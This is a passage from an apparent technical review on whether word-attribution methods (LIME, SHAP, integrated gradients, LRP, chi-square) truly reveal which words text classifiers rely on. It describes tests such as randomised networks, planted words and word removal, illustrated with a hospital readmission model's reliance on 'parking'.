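The review contains about 55 different words, so two random ten-word lists drawn from it would share about two. The SVM and BERT lists from the built-in measures therefore share fewer words than expected by chance. Every list except BERT's built-in one includes "fresh" and "favorite".

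LIME and a model's built-in measure can also disagree about the same model. Their lists shared nine words for XGBoost, five for the SVM, five for the recurrent network and one for BERT. The SVM result is surprising because this SVM is linear, and a linear model should be easy for LIME to describe. LIME's list had "the", "be" and "you", while the built-in list had "sauce", "seating" and "park". One reason may be that this SVM outputs only a label, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME a probability of 0.999 or 0.001. Removing a word then appears to have no effect unless it changes the label.

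Across all three tasks, the SVM and XGBoost shared more of their important words with each other than with the neural networks. Different models' word lists were more alike with LIME than with the built-in measures, probably because LIME depends only on the models' predictions. The overlap was not much greater among the few most important words, although Lai and colleagues had expected it to be. Longer texts mostly had less overlap. Of the three collections, the one with the longest texts averaged 164 words and punctuation marks per text, so lists for a discharge summary of several thousand words might agree even less.

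### The same prediction for different reasons

Two models that correctly classify the same texts get the same chi-square list. This would be a minor problem if models that make the same prediction also relied on the same words. Lai and colleagues tested this by comparing how much two models' important words overlapped when the models agreed on a text and when they disagreed.

For the film sentences, the overlap was generally greater when the models made the same prediction. For the hotel reviews, every method Lai and colleagues used sometimes gave a smaller overlap when the predictions matched, as did LIME for the Yelp reviews. They conclude that "different models agree for different reasons and also disagree for different reasons".

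Most of these agreements must have been correct predictions. On Yelp, the SVM classified 92.3 percent of the test reviews correctly and the recurrent network 93.9 percent, so both were right about at least 93 percent of the reviews on which they agreed. At least nine tenths of each model's correct subset also belonged to the other's. Their chi-square lists would therefore be very similar, even though the most important words in a given review often differed.

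This doesn't show how different the two models are overall. Lists for single reviews can differ more than lists for a whole class, and some of the differences come from the methods, as LIME's list for the SVM suggests.

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, trained a recurrent network with attention on MIMIC-III notes to predict whether patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Its AUC was 0.71. When they replaced its attention weights with weights calculated from a separate logistic regression based on word counts, the AUC fell only to 0.69. When they trained the network with the substitute weights from the start, the AUC was 0.71 again. For one note, the predicted probability changed from 0.798 to 0.800.

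The two sets of weights could emphasise considerably different words while giving nearly the same predictions.

Jain and colleagues also compared the original attention weights with gradients from the same network. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.37, meaning the two measures ranked roughly 69 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. For a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65, or 82 percent of pairs. Methods may therefore agree better on simpler models, including small convolutional networks.

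### Opposite signs for the same phrase

Even on a small convolutional network, two methods can contradict each other. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, applied several methods to networks much like Kim's, with one extra layer. One of their examples is an Amazon review titled "OK but not what I wanted", which a network classified as positive with a probability of only 0.514.

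LRP, applied to n-grams, ranked "not what I wanted" among the three strongest pieces of evidence for the positive class, while Grad-CAM-Text, a gradient-based method, ranked it among the three strongest against that class. LIME chose "comfortably" as evidence for the positive class, although the customer had complained that the handles "didn't fit comfortably".

Two methods can pick different words for the same network because one tends to select punctuation more often. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) reports that integrated gradients and two related methods select stop words and punctuation more often than other methods or people do. On average, punctuation marks made up about 10 percent of these three methods' top four choices.

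Sometimes the network's design shows which method is right. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze compared LIME with their version of LRP on two sentences and found that both highlighted the same most important words. But LIME also gave a small score to "can". No filter had kept that word after max pooling, so it had no influence on the output for that sentence. As with "food" in the toy network, the word may have mattered only in the altered copies that LIME made.

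### Lists for a whole class

The closest attribution-based counterpart to the readmission lists probably comes from Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual transformer, to sort web texts into eight types, such as "how-to" and "opinion". Like Liu and colleagues, they used only the texts that the model had classified correctly, but they took their scores from the network, by calculating integrated gradients and averaging them for each word.

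The training and scoring were repeated 100 times with different random divisions of the data. For "informational description", the ten words with the highest average scores included "lollies", "verdant" and "gerald". Nine of the ten were selected in only one run, and the tenth, "colin", in three. The highest-ranked word selected in more than 70 runs was "abstract", in 45th place.

Rönnqvist and colleagues therefore kept only words selected in more than 70 percent of the runs. On average, they had to go down to about rank 23,000 to find 100 such words. The transformer's words had an average selection rate of 74 percent, compared with 92 percent for the top words of an SVM trained on the same data. In 2026, Caraker and colleagues also found unstable SHAP rankings on most of their public datasets.

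Comparing a chi-square list with the attributions from a single training run would therefore depend partly on chance. If the test texts stayed the same, the chi-square list would change less between runs, since a new run affects it only by changing which texts the network misclassifies. This stability doesn't show that the list is faithful to the network, because a list computed without the network wouldn't change at all.

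An earlier version of the study, *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2021), mentions "many similarities" with word lists that other researchers produced by other methods, but doesn't measure the overlap.

The last step, sorting the words, can also change the list completely. In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) trained a Swedish BERT model to tell which of Sweden's two largest parties a parliamentary speech came from. They took the ten words with the highest LIME scores from each correctly classified speech, then sorted them once by average LIME score and once using word vectors to separate specialised political terms from general vocabulary.

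For the Moderates, the first method ranked "left-wing government", "poverty alleviation" and "benefits dependency" highest (each is one word in Swedish). The second ranked "expenditure area", "budget bill" and "employment tax credit" highest. The two methods had none of their top five words in common, although both used the same LIME results. The second list may be easier to read, but its order doesn't reflect how much each word influenced the classifier.

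### What people make of the words

If the methods disagree, one option is to ask people which words are better. In *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping*, Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018) did this with MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Clinicians had labelled 1,610 summaries for ten conditions, including advanced heart disease, depression and alcohol abuse. Gehrmann and colleagues trained a convolutional network of Kim's design for each condition. They also trained other models, including a random forest that received medical concepts extracted by the program cTAKES.

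The researchers ranked the network's phrases by how strongly the prediction error responded to small changes in each filter's output, and the random forest's concepts by that model's built-in measure of importance. Clinicians then rated the top five phrases and the top five concepts for each condition from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a direct indicator), without knowing where they came from. The network's phrases averaged 2.44 and the random forest's concepts averaged 1.9.

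In the published lists for alcohol abuse, the network's terms include "EtOH abuse" (EtOH means alcohol), "ETOH cirrhosis" and "heavy alcohol abuse", while the random forest's include "victim of abuse", "hypertension" and "sodium". Yet the network was no better at recognising alcohol abuse, with an F1 score of 0.81 compared with 0.82 for the best model that used the same selection of concepts.

The ratings measure how relevant the phrases are to the condition, not whether they are faithful to the model. A chi-square list of phrases might also have scored well, since "alcohol abuse" is presumably far more common in the summaries of patients with that condition. The first phrase on the network's list, "Consciousness Alert", sounds like part of a standard form. Because the measure has no sign, this phrase may even have counted against alcohol abuse. It would deserve a low rating for medical relevance,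 but the network may well have used it.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave people three tasks using the words. In the first, participants saw the highlights from two networks that had made the same prediction, one of them deliberately worse, and chose the more reasonable network. In the second, they saw only the three strongest pieces of evidence and guessed the class. In the third, they saw evidence for and against an uncertain prediction and guessed the true class. A correct answer scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if hesitant, and a wrong answer scored −1 or −0.5.

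The table shows average scores for Amazon reviews and then for abstracts of scientific papers. Half of the reviews were ones that both networks had misclassified, and half of the abstracts were ones that the single network used for that task had misclassified.

| Method | Find the better network | Guess the class | Correct uncertain predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random n-grams | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
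| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP, single words | 0.00 / −0.03 | 0.13 / 0.26 | −0.02 / −0.06 |
| LRP, n-grams | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |

LIME was clearly the best method for guessing the class but was almost useless for the other two tasks. For the Amazon reviews, no method was significantly better than random highlights at revealing the worse network, even though that network had an F1 score of 0.81 and the better one had 0.90. Checking whether a model's words look sensible may therefore not reveal that the model is bad.

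The second task provides some evidence about the models as well as about people. For misclassified texts, the right answer was the class that the network wrongly predicted. LIME scored 0.64 on these texts in both collections, while LRP with single words scored −0.01 on the reviews and 0.16 on the abstracts. LIME's words therefore pointed to the network's answer even when that answer was wrong. A chi-square list from the correct subset is computed without these texts.

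### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between explanation methods is stronger evidence that they are right when the methods are independent, but often they are not. For the toy sentence, LIME with equal weights and SHAP agreed exactly because both used the same altered copies of the sentence. Integrated gradients and LRP also agreed exactly with each other, but not with LIME and SHAP. Testing only one of these pairs would have missed the disagreement.

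Chi-square scores and attributions are calculated quite differently, but both are derived from the labelled texts. Training tends to make a network use words that are typical of a class, so its attributions will probably overlap somewhat with the chi-square list.

Suppose 20 words are equally typical of negative reviews. One network uses ten of them, and a second network uses the other ten. Even if both networks classify the same reviews correctly, a perfect attribution method would produce two lists with no words in common. The chi-square list would contain all 20 words for both networks, so it would include every word on either attribution list. This overlap would not show that chi-square scores identify the words a particular network uses, because the chi-square list is the same for both networks.

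Disagreement is not proof of a mistake either, because two methods may define a word's contribution differently.

Saeed, Alkhalisy and Khudhur (2025), in *Ensemble CNN with Feature Selection and Soft Voting for Document Classification*, used agreement between two methods to select words for classifying 2,225 BBC news articles into five topics. They kept only the words that had both high integrated gradients in a neural network and significant chi-square scores for the true labels. They gave these words to a random forest and to XGBoost, then combined the two models' predictions with the network's.

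The filter can remove words that a network uses but that aren't individually associated with the labels. This may help the tree-based models, but it makes the list less complete as an explanation of the network. In the 100 toy reviews, it would remove "good", "bad" and "not", the only words that matter. It would also keep a word that got a high attribution by mistake if the word was typical of a topic. Saeed and colleagues don't report how many words passed each test or how much the two selections overlapped, so readers can't tell from their results how often the methods agree.

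It is unclear which network the filter describes. Saeed and colleagues write that the attributions came from a network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers, but they also list this network as having played no part in selecting words. The attributions may instead have come from the plain convolutional network, which classified only 65.25 percent of the test articles correctly. The combination with a random forest reached 99.21 percent, and the one with XGBoost reached 100 percent. The selected words may therefore be excellent clues to the topic, but the plain network evidently makes poor use of them.

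## How can one test whether the model uses a high-scoring word?

Two kinds of experiment most directly test whether a network uses a word. We can change the network and see whether the list of high-scoring words changes too, which tests the method that produced the list. To test a single word, we can change the texts, or part of the network, and see whether the predictions change.

Testing whether a model uses a particular word requires a precise statement of the suspected shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, requires each candidate shortcut to be a rule that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a certain word or how often. It excludes rules that require understanding the text. "Contains 'parking' at least once" would qualify, but "mentions the hospital's surroundings" would not.

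### Replacing the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 percent of them. If the highlights stay much the same, the method can't be used to find faults in what the original network learned.

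Simple gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced the same highlights no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. These highlights resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image without using a network. Integrated gradients were harder to judge because the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals.

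The first test can be hard to apply to a chi-square list because a network with random weights may predict the same class for nearly every text. The correctly classified texts then all belong to that class, and there is no second class to compare them with. Drawing texts at random avoids this problem. In the readmission study, one would draw 267 of the roughly 354 readmitted patients' summaries and 269 of the others, matching the numbers the network classified correctly. Repeating the draw 1,000 times gives a range of scores for each word.

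If the published score of "parking" lies within the range of its scores from the random draws, the list is no evidence that the network uses the word. A score outside that range would show that the network's errors are related to "parking" or to something that occurs with it. The random draws will probably produce a list of sensible medical words, as the coin did in the earlier example.

The second test can give a misleading pass if someone recalculates the chi-square scores with the shuffled labels, because the list would then change completely even without a network.

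Zafar, Donini and colleagues applied a version of the first test to four transformers and four text datasets in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021). For each text, they took the most important quarter of the words and measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity. The table shows the average similarities in percent. Two random selections of this size would average about 14%.

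| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 68 | 69 |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Only SHAP clearly distinguished the untrained model from the trained ones. However, Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers on top of each pretrained transformer, so the "untrained" model kept most of what it had learned about language. Similar words for the trained and untrained models are therefore less surprising than they would be if the untrained network were fully random.

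Zafar and colleagues also removed words in order of importance until the prediction changed. Even for the untrained model, this took fewer words than removing them at random. They count this as a failure of the methods, but an untrained network also calculates its predictions from words, and a faithful method should find the words that affect those predictions. A good score on the removal test is therefore not evidence that a network has learned something sensible.

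Researchers now recommend the comparison for language models too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper reports that some internal measurements of a BERT model with random weights correlated significantly with the sentiment of film reviews, but only without a correction for the number of tests. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested models with up to seven billion parameters and found that automatic ratings of how well a description fits an internal feature were similar for trained and randomised models.

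Passing this test is a low bar. A list can change with the network and still be wrong about every network.

### Planting a word

Sarpong and Commey recommend using planted words to check whether a list is right, because the answer is then known in advance. People's opinions about which words are important can't show which words a model relies on.

Bastings and colleagues confirmed that their models relied on the invented words that determined the label, so they could check how often each explanation method ranked those words at the top. The table shows the share of planted words that each method found in short film reviews, first for a single word and then for two words whose order determined the label.

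| Method | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.29 / 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.83 | 0.29 / 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.77 |

Gradient size worked best for BERT but found only about half of the ordered words in the recurrent network. A method that works for one architecture may therefore fail for another. Bastings and colleagues did not test a convolutional network.

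Chi-square would easily find the single planted word but miss the ordered pair, because both words of the pair occur in texts of both classes. Finding the single word would not show that the network uses it, since the word would score high even if the network did not. A fair test of chi-square therefore needs a second planted word that the network has been shown not to use.

One way to guarantee that a network does not use a word is to delete the word from the network's input but leave it in the texts used for counting. Suppose there are 500 positive and 500 negative test texts, and a planted word occurs in 200 of the positive ones. A network that never receives the word correctly classifies 80 percent of the texts that contain it and 80 percent of those that don't. Another network receives the word and relies on it, so it correctly classifies all 200 texts that contain it and 80 percent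 of the rest.

| | All texts | Correct subset, word ignored | Correct subset, word used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 1,000 | 800 | 840 |
| Chi-square score of the word | 250 | 200 | 239 |
| Score divided by number of texts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The word would probably be at the top of both lists, so chi-square fails to show which network uses it. Comparing the correct subset with the full data works better, since the score per text rises only for the network that uses the word. The rise is small because the other network was already right about most of these texts. With fewer texts, random variation could easily hide the rise.

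The same test should apply to attribution methods. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that a watermark in an image can receive a high attribution merely because it acts as a suppressor, like "checklist" in the hospital forms. In that case, the attribution may be faithful even though the watermark is not a shortcut.

### Removing the word from the texts

Planted words test the method. For a real word on the list, the test is to remove it and run the network again:

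1. Pick 99 random control words that occur in about as many test texts as the word in question.
2. Remove the word from every text that contains it and record how much the network's output changes.
3. Do the same for each control word.
4. Compare the average changes.

The controls need to be as common as the high-scoring words because removing a common word alters more texts, and chi-square lists favour common words. The difference between the two class scores is a better measure than the probability, which hardly changes when the network is very confident. If the difference falls from 6 to 5, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.993, but if the difference falls from 1 to 0, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.50.

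If a word is no different from the 99 controls, there is a one in 100 chance that removing it has a larger effect than removing any of them. Testing 20 such words should therefore produce 0.2 false alarms on average.

If removing a word has little effect, the network may ignore the word, or other words in the text may provide the same evidence. For example, when "campus", "parking" and "garage" always occur together, removing any one of them may change nothing even though the network relies on the phrase. Words that usually occur together should therefore also be removed together.

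The test may also be too weak to detect an effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* describes a check that uses edits whose effect is known in advance. Some edits deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, and others added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence. The language model's output moved in the expected direction for 77 percent of the deletions and 70 percent of the additions. The attribution methods then identified the internal features that had changed fairly well after additions (an AUC of 0.792) but hardly better than chance after deletions (0.520). It therefore makes sense to first test a word that is known to matter, and to add the suspect word to texts that lack it as well as removing it from texts that contain it.

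### Are the altered texts a fair test?

A common objection is that texts with missing words are unlike the texts the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this problem can be for images. They replaced a random 90 percent of each photograph with a constant colour, and the network's accuracy fell from about 77 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 percent. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed, so the first network must have failed largely because they were unlike its training images.

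Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue instead, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, that for one particular trained model it is clear why the output changed, because only the input was different. But the model has learned nothing about texts with missing words, so its response to them depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights, while readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from the data.

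The test result also depends on how the words are removed. When Hase and colleagues removed random words from film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate if they replaced the word vectors with zeros than if they used a mask symbol that BERT had seen in training. *ICE* (2026) reports that the removal method can even reverse a verdict on faithfulness. Replacing words with other text instead of deleting them raised GPT-2's score on Hindi texts from 65.4 to 68.8 percent, but the same change made the explanations for Llama 3.1 "anti-faithful".

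Hase and colleagues suggest also training the model on copies of the texts with most of the words removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. It is a good idea for anyone about to train a classifier, but it produces a different model, so it can't show how an existing network made its predictions.

Removing one word from a long discharge summary is a much smaller change than erasing 90 percent of a photograph, but it can still create phrases that were not in the text. For example, if "just" has the vector (0, 0), the toy network predicts "positive" for the sentence "the food was not just good". Deleting "just" creates the phrase "not good" and changes the prediction to "negative", even though neither filter responds to "just".

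In a network with one layer of filters, a cleaner test is to leave the text unchanged and exclude every n-gram containing the word from max pooling. Each filter then passes on its largest response to the remaining n-grams. Excluding "just" changes nothing in the example, whereas excluding "not" from "the food was not good" still reverses the prediction. This test avoids creating artificial phrases, but the final layer may still receive an unusual combination of responses.

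### Switching off filters

One can also switch off whole filters. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues developed FIND so that people could do this without reading any weights. Each of their networks had only 30 filters. For each filter, ten people saw a word cloud of the n-grams that max pooling had kept and judged which class these n-grams suited. If the majority disagreed with the class that the filter supported in the final layer, FIND switched the filter off and retrained the final layer.

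Researchers first checked whether people could tell good filters from bad ones by their word clouds. In a network trained on restaurant reviews, switching off the ten best-rated filters lowered the F1 score, while switching off the ten worst-rated filters slightly raised it. The word clouds therefore contained information about what the filters contributed.

The next networks classified short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, and they often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. Based on people's answers, FIND switched off about 11 of the 30 filters. A measure of how far false positives differed between men and women fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149. When one person switched off every filter that responded prominently to gendered words, the bias fell further, while the F1 score fell only from 0.950 to 0.933.

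On abusive messages, however, people's choices unexpectedly increased the gender bias. They had kept many filters that responded to abusive phrases about women, because those phrases suited the "abusive" class. Removing all filters with gendered words reduced most measures of the bias but lowered the F1 score by 4 percent on the original collection.

In a third experiment, the networks classified newsgroup posts as Christianity or atheism. The word clouds for atheism featured names such as "Keith" and "Schneider", presumably of people who often posted there. Switching off about 14 filters lowered the F1 score on these posts from 0.853 to 0.828, but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two topics. The networks had evidently relied on patterns that didn't work on the web pages. Because nearly half of the filters were switched off, though, the result can't show how much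 any single name contributed.

One can test a word on a chi-square list by switching off the filters that most often keep n-grams containing it and comparing the effect with that of switching off the same number of random filters. The final layer should not be retrained, because the remaining filters could then compensate for the missing ones. A large effect shows that these filters matter, but it may not come from the word, since a filter may keep "parking garage" in one summary and an unrelated phrase in the next. A small effect may mean that other filters respond to the same word. Excluding the word's n-grams from max pooling in all filters avoids both problems.

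### Retraining on the top words

Some researchers instead train a new network on only the top-ranked words. In *Interpreting convolutional networks trained on textual data*, Marzban and Crick (2020) did this for a film review classifier with two layers of filters. They ranked 23,363 words by how strongly the first-layer filters could respond to them, then trained new networks on different selections of words.

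| Words available to the new network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All words | 85.33% |
| Top 5 percent | 84.42% |
| Random 5 percent | 64.29% |
| All except the top 5 percent | 74.52% |

The top 5 percent of words contain most of the information needed to classify a review. This doesn't show that the first network used these words, because the new networks learned independently from the labels. Someone could select words by chi-square before training any network, as Yang and Pedersen did, and a classifier trained on those words would probably do well too.

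The random selection is also a weak control, because most words in a vocabulary are rare, so many reviews would contain hardly any of the selected ones. Random words that are as frequent as the high-scoring words would be a fairer comparison.

Marzban and Crick's ranking may even depend very little on what the filters learned. They multiplied each number in a word's vector by the matching weight at each position of each filter, dropped the signs and added everything up. The sum can be rearranged as

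$$I(w)=\sum_i |w_i|\;\sum_{\text{filters, positions}} |F_i|,$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th number in the word's vector and $F_i$ is the matching filter weight. The second sum is the same for every word. If it is also similar for every $i$, the words with the largest numbers in their vectors come first, whatever the filters respond to. Random filters might produce almost the same ranking, which the test of Adebayo and colleagues would reveal.

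The reverse procedure is to remove the top-ranked features and retrain. Hooker and colleagues proposed it for images, to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar inputs. They acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one being explained, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original network.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that this test can favour an explanation that contains no information about the model. To adapt their argument to words, suppose a text is positive if it contains *w* and negative otherwise, while *v* is unrelated to the label. A badly trained model relies on *v*, and a faithful method identifies *v*. Removing *v* and retraining does not reduce accuracy, because the new model can learn to use *w*. A method that picks *w* for every model, as chi-square does, gets a much better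 result, because a model retrained without *w* can only guess.

In experiments with images, Song and colleagues blurred the maps of important pixels. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons.

### Testing "parking"

Liu and colleagues did not report any of these tests for the readmission network. Anyone with the network and the discharge summaries could run most of them in a few steps:

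1. Find the lines that contain "parking" in all 708 test summaries, including the errors, and note which words always occur with it.
2. Compare its chi-square score with the scores from 1,000 random draws of 267 and 269 summaries.
3. Exclude all n-grams containing any word of these lines from max pooling, and record the change in the difference between the class scores.
4. Do the same with 99 other lines of similar length that occur in about as many summaries.
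5. Add the directions to summaries that lack them, in the place where they usually appear.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with several newly trained networks.

If excluding the directions lowers the score for readmission more than excluding any of the other 99 lines does, and adding them raises it, then the network uses the directions. To test whether "parking" matters by itself, one would exclude only the n-grams containing that word, although the result may differ between training runs if "garage" is an equally good clue.

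If neither change has much effect, the next step is to repeat the test with a word that should matter, perhaps "bipap". If it has no effect either, the test may be too weak, or the summaries may contain so much other evidence that no single word makes a difference. If "bipap" has a clear effect and the directions have none, even in summaries where the network is uncertain, the network probably ignores the directions.

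The word "parking" may mark people who get their regular care at this hospital, so a network that uses it could still be right about the patients in this database. Testing whether relying on the word is a problem would require summaries from patients whose readmissions to other hospitals are also recorded.
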